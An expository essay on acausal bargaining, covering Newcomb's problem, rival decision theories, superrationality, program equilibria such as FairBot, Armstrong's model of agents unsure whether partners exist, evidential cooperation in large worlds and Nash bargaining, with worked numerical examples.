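# Selection pressure in acausal bargaining among agents that model one another

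## Background: choosing when another agent has predicted the choice

In acausal bargaining, agents that cannot communicate with or affect one another try to reach an outcome that benefits them all, each acting on what it can work out about the others. Suppose an agent wants the favour of one such partner, the partner can predict the agent's behaviour, and other agents want the same favour. Could wanting that favour change the agent's goals?

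Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether a prediction can give anyone a reason to act, and they have not settled the question. Acausal bargaining makes sense under only some of their answers.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice and filled the boxes, and it can no longer change their contents. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

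Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. A one-boxer can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, which is $990,000. A two-boxer can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000. But the money is already in place when the agent chooses. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it yields exactly $1,000 more in either case.

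The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If its accuracy is q, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when q × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, which happens when q is above 0.5005. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was.

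### The same problem with a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the one-shot version, the players meet only once, so neither can punish the other later. Suppose the second player is a perfect psychological copy of the first, in a separate room, reasoning about the same choice in the same way.

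In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give each copy $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem. Defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000, and the copy's cooperation corresponds to the full box. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, so anyone who one-boxes but defects against a copy has to explain why the two cases differ.

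### Four theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected outcome. It cannot affect the prediction or the copy's choice, so it holds both fixed when comparing its options, and therefore takes both boxes and defects.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value given that it performs that act, written E(V | act). One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, and cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, so an EDT agent one-boxes and cooperates. CDT instead ranks acts by E(V | do(act)). The "do", from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation, means that the agent imagines intervening to set the act, so that only the act's effects change with it.

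Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, moves the "do" to the output of a mathematical function. An FDT agent regards its decision as that output and asks which output would be best, given that anything computing the same function produces the same output. The copy computes this function, and so, in effect, does the predictor, because it has an accurate model of the agent. FDT agents therefore one-box and cooperate, without supposing that any signal runs from the choice back to the prediction.

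In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) and asked the reader to imagine being an algorithm that receives its own source code and all its memories as input and must produce an output. A UDT agent picks a policy, a complete mapping from possible observations to actions. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, defines the best policy as the one that looks best by the agent's *prior* beliefs, those it held before it observed anything. UDT also recommends one-boxing and cooperating.

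Another case separates EDT from FDT and UDT. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is safe, paying causes nothing good and is no longer evidence of anything good, since he already knows he was rescued. A CDT or EDT agent would therefore keep the money, and the driver, foreseeing this, would leave it to die. An FDT agent pays, so it gets the ride. The case resembles trade more closely than the boxes do, because one party has to deliver after it has already received its benefit.

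| Theory | Newcomb's problem | One-shot dilemma with a copy | Paying the driver, once safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | defects | refuses |
| EDT | takes one box | cooperates | refuses |
| FDT | takes one box | cooperates | pays |
| UDT | takes one box | cooperates | pays |

Choosing a policy in advance is not enough to secure cooperation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) found in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an updateless version of CDT one-boxes but still defects against a copy of itself. It one-boxes because the predictor's guess depends causally on its policy, and it defects because the copy's policy doesn't, even though both policies come from the same source code. To cooperate, the agent must also regard its policy as something logical that it shares with the copy.

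That notion of logical dependence is the weak point in FDT. The agent has to imagine its decision function returning an answer that the function does not return, which is like imagining that a particular sum came out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they say that discovering these dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues go further and say that FDT agents cannot yet find out what they need to know "even in principle". They also find FDT and UDT hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, though both seem to aim at the same notion of dependence.

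### How much correlation is enough

Exact copies are a limiting case. Take a dilemma with smaller payoffs, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, with 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the player left cooperating. Suppose that, whichever act an agent chooses, the other player makes the same choice with probability p. An EDT agent then does this sum:

- Cooperating brings 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3p.
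- Defecting brings 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so it is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p.

It cooperates when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, that is, when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8 at p = 0.8, but at p = 0.7 cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2. A CDT agent instead assigns a fixed probability r to the other's cooperation, regardless of its own choice. It values cooperating at 3r and defecting at 1 + 4r, so it defects for every possible r.

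In general, p must exceed a threshold of A/(A + B), where A is the gap between the lone defector's payoff and the lone cooperator's (here 5) and B is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (here 2). A larger B lowers the threshold, so a weaker correlation is enough to justify cooperating. With the million-dollar payoffs, the threshold is again 0.5005.

The value of p has to hold for *each* choice, and a record of past matches does not establish that. Two agents that always defect have matched every time, but their record is no evidence of what one would do if the other cooperated.

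### From Newcomb to superrationality

Most of the early work defended the dominance argument. Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal way of computing expected utility in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and in 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the proposal and distinguished causal from evidential theories. The best-known advocate of cooperation, Hofstadter, came from outside philosophy. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described writing to twenty friends and offering each a one-shot dilemma against the other nineteen, with the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used above, in dollars. Each would collect $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

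His argument runs as follows. If reason alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for everyone who reasons correctly, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country get the same answer when they divide 507 by 13. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter called players *superrational* when they reason in this way and count on one another to do so, and to count on it in turn. (Fourteen of the twenty defected anyway.)

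The argument depends heavily on that mutual confidence, as a case Hofstadter took from his friend Bob Wolf shows. Twenty people each sit before a button. Anyone who pushes it is certain to get $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. On average, refraining earns at least as much as pushing only if each of the other nineteen refrains with a probability of roughly 0.89 or more, assuming they decide independently. Hofstadter worried that clever players would notice this, start to doubt one another, and then doubt one another more because the doubt was reasonable.

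Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. Abram Demski, the lead writer of the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, infers from Hofstadter's examples that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they also controlled the other player's policy. Gary Drescher developed the idea further in his book *Good and Real* (2006), calling his approach acausal subjunctive morality. An agent that knows it is similar to another can use facts about its own behaviour, or even its own source code, to predict what the other will do, which gives it reason to cooperate. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade places Drescher between Hofstadter and the idea of trade proper, because his approach still needs agents that are identical or at least alike.

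### The causal theorist's objection

Causal theorists object that this reasoning confuses a sign with a cause. The other player's choice is already fixed, or at least beyond the agent's influence. Cooperating may be welcome evidence that a twin cooperates too, but it does not cause the twin to cooperate. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, calls such an act "auspicious but not efficacious". The objection applies even if the predictor is perfect, because a one-boxer who receives the million would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it contained.

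Causal theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this shows one-boxing to be rational, since a sufficiently odd predictor can reward any kind of foolishness. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such predictors are possible (one could pay people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet) but object that Newcomb's predictor is different. It pays for an expected *act*, however the agent arrives at it, and anyone can perform the act. They add that the dominance argument assumes its conclusion, because it compares acts while holding the prediction fixed, and the two sides disagree about whether to hold it fixed.

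That last reply seems right, but it also applies to FDT. FDT's comparison lets the prediction vary with the act, and a causal theorist has been given no independent reason to compare acts that way. Comparing winnings does not settle the disagreement either. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of the proposal, accepts that two-boxers mostly leave with $1,000 and one-boxers mostly with a million, but still holds that two-boxing is rational.

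Causal theorists concede that a CDT agent can have an ordinary causal reason to change its own character. Weirich writes that a rational person may well cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor has made its study, because the disposition will cause a favourable prediction. This reason lapses when the agent has no causal contact with the predictor, since changing its character then cannot affect the predictor's prediction. A consistent CDT agent therefore has no grounds for bargaining with agents it cannot causally affect, unless it suspects that it is itself a simulation which the predictor is running.

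### Copies, correlations and predictions

Discussions of these cases often slide between three relations that an agent can stand in to another.

An agent is a *copy* of another if it runs the same decision procedure. Two copies' choices are as closely linked as possible if both receive the same inputs, but a copy that has seen different evidence may choose differently.

*Correlation* is broader, and means only that one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. It may come from shared reasoning, a common upbringing, or nothing relevant. The standard example imagines a lesion that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so the simplest form of EDT advises against it. Defenders of EDT reply that a person who notices her own craving already has that evidence, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think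 the example is so confused that it should no longer be used. FDT disregards the lesion because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision, but it does take an imperfect correlation into account when the correlation comes from similar decision procedures. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes two players whose decisions correlate at 80%. An FDT agent that considers cooperating assigns a 0.8 chance to the other player cooperating too. The FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because the two do not share a decision function.

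Some correlations between agents' choices exist only because the agents believe in them. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report on choices made by agents who may be duplicates, describes "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's decision relates to the decisions of others that are true if the agents hold them. Two agents who both believe their choices are linked will act on that belief, which makes it true, whereas two similar agents who both reject it will both defect.

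A predictor need not resemble the agent it *predicts*. Newcomb's predictor needs only an accurate model of the chooser, and may share neither her goals nor her way of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, which agree because both do the sum correctly. Errors in the model weaken the link between prediction and choice without destroying it. The chooser may be unable to predict the predictor in return. Being predicted gives her a reason to act only if the predictor's behavior depends on what it predicts. For example, an FDT agent can be certain that a CDT agent will defect, and the CDT agent gains nothing from being predicted. Newcomb's problem stipulates the necessary dependence in its rule for filling the box. A distant agent with its own goals follows no such rule, and would need a reason to base its behavior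 on a prediction about someone it will never meet.

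## How two agents can trade without any contact

An agent has a reason to base its behaviour on a prediction about a stranger if the stranger is doing the same. Each could follow the rule "I will help you if you would help me". But the rule is circular, because each agent's choice depends on the other's. If each must predict the other's choice before making its own, neither ever decides.

Game theorists and computer scientists have found several ways out of this circle for computer programs, whose behaviour follows from code that other programs can read. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects, and the players get the resulting payoffs. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

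The examples below use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives the other $3 (cooperates) or takes $1 for herself (defects). Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $4.

### Comparing source code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) has both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Caspar Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

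Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs of this kind can hold players to any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure while everyone else was punishing them. In the game above, one player might cooperate every time while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first then averages $1.80 and the second $3.40, and the first accepts this because she would get at most $1 by switching programs. A very large range of deals is therefore stable, so the players still need a way to choose one.

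The method breaks easily. Two programs written with the same intention defect against each other if one contains an extra space or reads "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players without any contact would need luck to choose the same one. A looser test can be exploited. In Daniel Filan's interview *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, described an early programming tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

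### Simulating the other program

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The obvious design runs the opponent's program and copies its action. Two programs of this design never finish when they play each other, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used chance to end the loop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 5%:

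1. The first program makes a random draw. With probability 0.05 it cooperates and stops.
2. With probability 0.95 it runs the second program, which makes a draw of its own. That run also stops with probability 0.05, and otherwise runs the first program again.
3. Eventually some run stops and returns "cooperate". The run that started it copies this answer, and so does each run above it, until the answer reaches the top and the first program cooperates.

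Each run has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last, so the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 program runs on average, though nearly 5% of chains exceed 60. With ε at 1%, the average rises to 100.

A program that always defects against this one gets $4 if the 5% draw comes up and $1 otherwise, an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = $1.15, compared with $3 for cooperating. Cheating occasionally also earns less than cooperating, because the simulated opponent cheats as often as the real one. A program that cooperates 95% of the time averages about $2.91. A constant defector's average rises with ε and reaches $3 at ε = 2/3, which is the limit Oesterheld gives for the equilibrium under these payoffs.

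The design resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In Oesterheld's version, the earlier rounds happen only inside the simulation, but they provide the threat of retaliation that a one-shot game otherwise lacks. He proved that other strategies for repeated two-player games can be adapted in the same way and keep their properties, including how far an opponent can exploit them.

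Simulation works less well with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a program with two opponents has to simulate both of them. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is 1.9 at ε = 5%, so the runs multiply instead of dying out.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

The third construction uses proofs instead of simulation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove nothing false, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

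When FairBot meets another FairBot, both programs cooperate. This result is much less obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Andrew Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question without hints, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

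The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system of axioms proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. This is surprising because the sentence looks harmless whatever P is, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then takes four steps:

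1. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, and the first cooperates if B is provable. Both facts follow from the source code, so the system can prove them.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
3. Step 2 is itself provable, and it has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P. The system therefore proves "A and B".
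4. Each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

The logic does not inherently favour cooperation. As Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels, and the programs end up taking whichever action they try to prove the other will take. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will defect.

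Barasz and colleagues proved their results for idealised agents that can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only proofs below some number of characters still cooperate if both limits are large enough. The limits can differ, and the programs can be written in different languages.

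Like Oesterheld's simulating program, FairBot has the weakness of cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally. It gives up $1 each time for nothing, since those programs would have paid anyway. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. An agent that helps everyone therefore gets nothing from a counterparty like PrudentBot, which helps only when it would otherwise lose the other agent's help.

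Agents that have never communicated may well have chosen different methods. Oesterheld showed that they can still cooperate in the two-player dilemma. His simulating program, FairBot, and a variant of FairBot that cooperates once it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will too" all cooperate with one another. The variant's proof is easy against the simulating program, which cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies the variant's move. PrudentBot can join them if it tolerates a small chance, of at least ε, that its opponent cooperates with a defector. Only the program that compares source code cannot join, because it defects against all the others.

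### What distant agents lack

In all these cases, a player submits the program. Doing so has an ordinary causal influence on what the other program does, so even a CDT agent would submit a cooperative one. But Critch observes that the program itself outputs its decision only after the other program has been reading its code, which is the causal path by which it benefits. A distant agent is in the program's position, except that its counterparty has no code to read.

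Stuart Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019) contrasts a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room with one against a copy in another universe. The agent will interact with the first copy after both have decided but will never interact with the second, and Armstrong reserves the term "fully" acausal trade for the second case. Program games are closer to the first, because both players submit their code to the same computer and collect their winnings from the same game. In fully acausal trade, an agent changes something in its own part of the world because the other agent would value the change, and hopes that the other is doing the same.

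The agents must also work out which other agents exist to trade with. In *Acausal trade: being unusual* (2017), Armstrong stresses that distant agents know nothing about one another individually. An agent may have a statistical picture of how universes begin and how often life evolves, and it may have run some simulations. From these it can estimate which kinds of agent exist and what each kind would do. Its counterparty's predictions about it are estimates of the same sort.

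Program equilibrium is an analogy for trade at a distance. Filan suggests that the proof-based results are meant to model agents that have good beliefs about each other but may not have proofs. He adds that it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, and Oesterheld agrees that the mathematics differs somewhat from how this would work in practice.

### Whether arguments can replace simulation

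Two agents can trade acausally by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, without simulating each other in full. Critch, in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), considers simulation an inefficient way to reach an agreement. A full simulation of the other agent would include that agent's simulation of the first, so every run would have to wait for another run inside it, and the agents would run out of memory. An argument avoids this problem because it can refer to the other agent's argument without carrying it out. Critch cites Löb's theorem and a related result, Payor's Lemma, which he considers simpler and more efficient.

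He is right about the running time in the cases that logicians have worked out. Two simulating programs need about 1/ε runs, so lowering ε to make them harder to exploit also makes them slower, whereas two FairBots need only find one proof, whose length does not depend on ε. The difference is smaller if the simulating programs can also reason a little about each other. Oesterheld notes that a program could analyse both programs' code, see that they will only call each other until a draw succeeds, and choose the length of the chain at random without running it.

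The main doubt is whether agents can prove anything useful about each other. FairBot is a few lines long, and its proof uses little more than its definition. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, may be difficult or impossible, so they study simulation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, likewise calls proving the behaviour of an arbitrary program very challenging, and adds that simulation can take a long time. If distant agents reason in too many different ways for any short description to cover, an agent might need accurate simulations of them after all.

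The proof of cooperation starts from the fact that the other program cooperates if it finds a certain proof. Each FairBot learns this fact by reading the other program, but a distant agent has to assume it. Even if the distant agent has a short, correct proof that an imagined counterparty with a suitable decision rule would cooperate, it still has to judge how likely such a counterparty is to exist.

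### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong built a simple model of how trade is affected when agents are unsure whether the others exist. Each agent sits alone in a room, can act only there, and will never meet the others. Each can give up some of its own utility to raise another's.

Two agents are in mirrored positions, and each can help the other at a loss to itself that starts small and grows. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, the next small increase lowers its own utility by x per unit, so giving x lowers it by x²/2 in total. Armstrong assumes that both agents follow a functional decision theory and split the gains equally, so each treats its own choice of x as also settling the other's.

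If both agents certainly exist, each gives until it would lose as much by giving the next unit as it would gain from the unit it gets back, which happens at x = 1. Each agent then loses 0.5 by giving and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now let q be the probability that the other agent exists. An agent that gives x loses x²/2 whether or not the other exists, but receives x in return only with probability q. Its expected gain is therefore qx − x²/2, which is highest when the marginal loss, x, equals q. The agent then gives q, loses q²/2, and expects to receive q² in return, for an expected gain of q²/2.

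| Probability that the other exists (q) | Help given | Cost | Expected help received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When q falls from 1 to 0.1, the gain falls a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 0.005. Armstrong calls this the *double decrease*. A partner that is ten times less likely to exist also gives ten times less if it does exist, because it is just as unsure that the first agent exists. Anything else that makes a partner less likely to reciprocate, such as an incompatible decision theory, has a similar effect.

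Having many possible partners can make up for uncertainty about whether each one exists. If helping one partner makes it no harder or easier to help another, a hundred possible partners, each with probability q = 0.1 of existing, offer the same total gain as one certain partner. On average ten of the hundred exist, so ten real partners whose existence is uncertain provide as much gain as one whose existence is known.

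The double decrease also depends on when the agents make the deal. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* (2017), Armstrong imagines disembodied negotiators who represent each utility function before the universe begins, when nobody knows who will exist. If the two agents are equally likely to exist, their negotiators agree that each will give until its marginal cost reaches 1, however small q is, and the double decrease disappears. But an agent that then comes to exist loses 0.5 by honouring the deal and, at q = 0.1, expects to gain only 0.1. It has a reason to honour the deal only if it still chooses policies from the standpoint it would have had before it existed, which is an extreme form of updatelessness. Armstrong leaves such deals out of his basic model. He also finds that the double decrease gets worse when agents join a network only if they themselves gain, because those that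 would lose stay out.

### Cooperation that rests on correlation

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a version of acausal trade in which no agent needs to predict any particular trading partner. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) set out the argument under the name multiverse-wide superrationality.

Oesterheld begins with a variant of Hofstadter's game for twenty players who think alike. Each player either cooperates, which gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, or defects, which gives her $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Even a weak correlation between the players' choices is enough to justify cooperating. Suppose a player's cooperating makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by d. She then expects an extra 38d dollars from them, which is more than the $5 she gives up by cooperating when d is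 above about 0.13.

Oesterheld thinks we probably live in a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many intelligent beings beyond our reach, some of whom think about such choices as we do. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a little further, which is worth 1 by its own standards, or do something worth 100 to agents elsewhere that value things like art and science. Somewhere else, an agent that values art has plenty of it and could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little art. If the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second is generous too, both do better by helping. With a single partner in the reverse position, d, the amount by which one agent's helping raises the probability that the other helps, would only have to exceed 0.01.

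The number of similar agents matters to this argument in two ways. First, if the universe is large enough, some suitable partners almost certainly exist, so the agent avoids the heavy discount that Armstrong's model applies to a single partner that may not exist. Second, many weak correlations can add up. If the donation game had a thousand other players, d would need to exceed only 0.0025. This holds only if each additional player can do something the agent values, and distant agents may not know what the agent values or may have no easy way to promote it.

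Those partners must also reason like the agent but want different things. If only agents with the same goals reasoned alike, there would be little to trade, because each would already be doing what the others wanted. Oesterheld argues that agents with very different values can make decisions in the same way. Under ECL, an agent also has reason to help others that can do nothing for it, because its generosity may be evidence about a third agent that can help it, even though it cannot help that agent. ECL therefore doesn't require any pair of agents to exchange anything, whereas each of the programs above cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates back.

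FairBot cooperates because it learns what its opponent will do, but in ECL that kind of knowledge can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players' replies, and who tells a player on her way to post her answer that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she defects. If every player hears a similar forecast, they all defect. The players could avoid this by committing to cooperate before they heard any forecast, as an updateless agent in effect does. Distant agents get no such forecasts, and Oesterheld thinks that superrationality applies better to them than to people on Earth, who usually have other evidence about one another.

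The argument depends most on the size of d, which an agent cannot check because it will never observe the other agents' behaviour. Oesterheld doubts that decision-makers are often as similar as they are in the thought experiments. He writes that if he received such a letter, he would not regard his own choice as making the others' nearly certain. A large population makes up for a small d, but not for a d of zero.

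### Agents that know they are unusual

Some agents have reason to think their own d is close to zero. Armstrong imagines a population of humans with a shared utility function, one of whom will be given complete control over what humanity pursues. The person chosen happens to make decisions in a way that has no connection with how anyone else does. Distant agents cannot know this. They base their expectations of humanity on what typical humans would do, so they will treat humanity the same way whatever she decides, and she loses nothing by keeping everything. If her values also differ from those of other humans, she has even less reason to trade, because what distant agents do for humanity is worth little to her.

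This loophole works only for an agent that is unusual by accident, so the community cannot exploit it on purpose. If humans arranged to hand control to somebody with an unusual decision procedure, the arrangement would itself be typical human behavior, which distant agents could predict.

Rare agents also get worse terms of trade. Suppose a distant counterparty certainly exists but assigns an unusual agent only a 1% chance of existing. Under the rule from the rooms model, each gives help until its marginal cost equals the probability that the other exists, so the counterparty gives 0.01 and the unusual agent gives 1. The unusual agent gives up 0.5 for help worth 0.01, so it does better not to trade unless the two can settle on other terms.

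An unusual agent can take its own existence as evidence that agents of its kind are more common than it had thought. But only agents of that kind have this evidence, so it mostly improves their prospects of trading with one another. Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough and their utility functions differ enough, there may be no acausal trade.

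## How the gains are divided and who gives way

Two distant agents may each have good reason to expect the other's help but not know how much each should give, and they cannot negotiate. Armstrong's rooms model avoids this problem by assuming an equal split. That assumption suits agents in symmetric positions, but agents may also differ in their resources, their goals and what they expect of each other.

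### Too many stable deals

Tennenholtz's result about program games is a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result showing that a game has a very wide range of equilibria. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it, the theorem also sets the limit of that range: no equilibrium gives a player less than her *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as she can.

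In the dilemma where each player either gives the other $3 or takes $1 for herself, that limit is $1. The theorem therefore allows both a deal that gives each player $3 and a deal that gives one player $1 and the other about $3.67, and it does not favor either one.

Binding agreements do not remove the difficulty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares (drives on) or swerves:

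| First driver / second driver | Second dares | Second swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The drivers could agree to toss a coin for who dares, which is worth 3 to each on average. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve expects 5 from daring, so she will refuse the toss, and each driver may think this of the other.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they want and only need a way to reach it together. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and the agents prefer different ones. Programs such as FairBot solve the prisoner's dilemma as a collective action problem, but they do not solve bargaining problems.

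### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known rule for choosing among possible deals is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the players' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if they reach no deal.

Suppose two players can share $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. An even split gives a product of 5 × 5 = 25, and a split of 6 and 4 gives 24, so the solution is $5 each. If the first player would instead have $2 without a deal, and x is her share, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x). This is highest at x = 6, so she gets $6. Her share rises because she has less to lose if they fail to agree.

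Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- It leaves no possible gain unused.
- Swapping the players' names only swaps their payoffs.
- Measuring one player's utility on a different scale changes nothing.
- Removing deals that the players would not have chosen changes nothing.

The condition about scales matters for distant agents, which have no common currency. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on either person's goals. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit spent on her goals. Bob has diminishing returns. He gets √(2x) units of utility when x units are spent on his goals, counted separately for Alice's spending and his own.

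At the disagreement point, each spends everything on their own goals, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob, and Bob keeps 1.85 and spends 3.15 on Alice. Alice then gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Both gain because the first units Alice spends on Bob help him more than the last units he spent on himself.

### Treutlein's model of cooperation without contact

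Nobody makes or rejects an offer in ECL, but each agent still has to guess which compromise the others are pursuing. Treutlein therefore models ECL as bargaining under incomplete information. His players live in separate universes, and each has a *type*, which covers its values and its circumstances. A player knows its own type and assigns probabilities to everyone else's. Treutlein assumes that all players start from the same prior probabilities, and that a player's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each universe. (This sum excludes some values, such as a concern for average happiness across all universes.)

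When there are many players, nearly all of a player's expected utility comes from what the others do. A compromise therefore benefits a player if it expects to gain more from players with other values than it loses because players who share its values also compromise.

Treutlein proves that, under mild conditions, players waste possible gains unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. The weights determine how the gains are divided. Oesterheld had suggested setting them by rescaling each utility function to have the same variance, but Treutlein shows that this can leave a player worse off than if nobody had compromised. In his example, the rescaling changes one player's utility from 0 to 3 and the other's from 0 to −1, so the second player would refuse.

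Treutlein instead proposes the Nash solution as a *focal point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. One agent's use of a rule is evidence about strangers only if the strangers are likely to find the same rule. He thinks they are more likely to find a simple rule that follows from plausible conditions, especially one that economists on Earth have already discovered. He says he bases this on psychological plausibility and not on any game-theoretic analysis.

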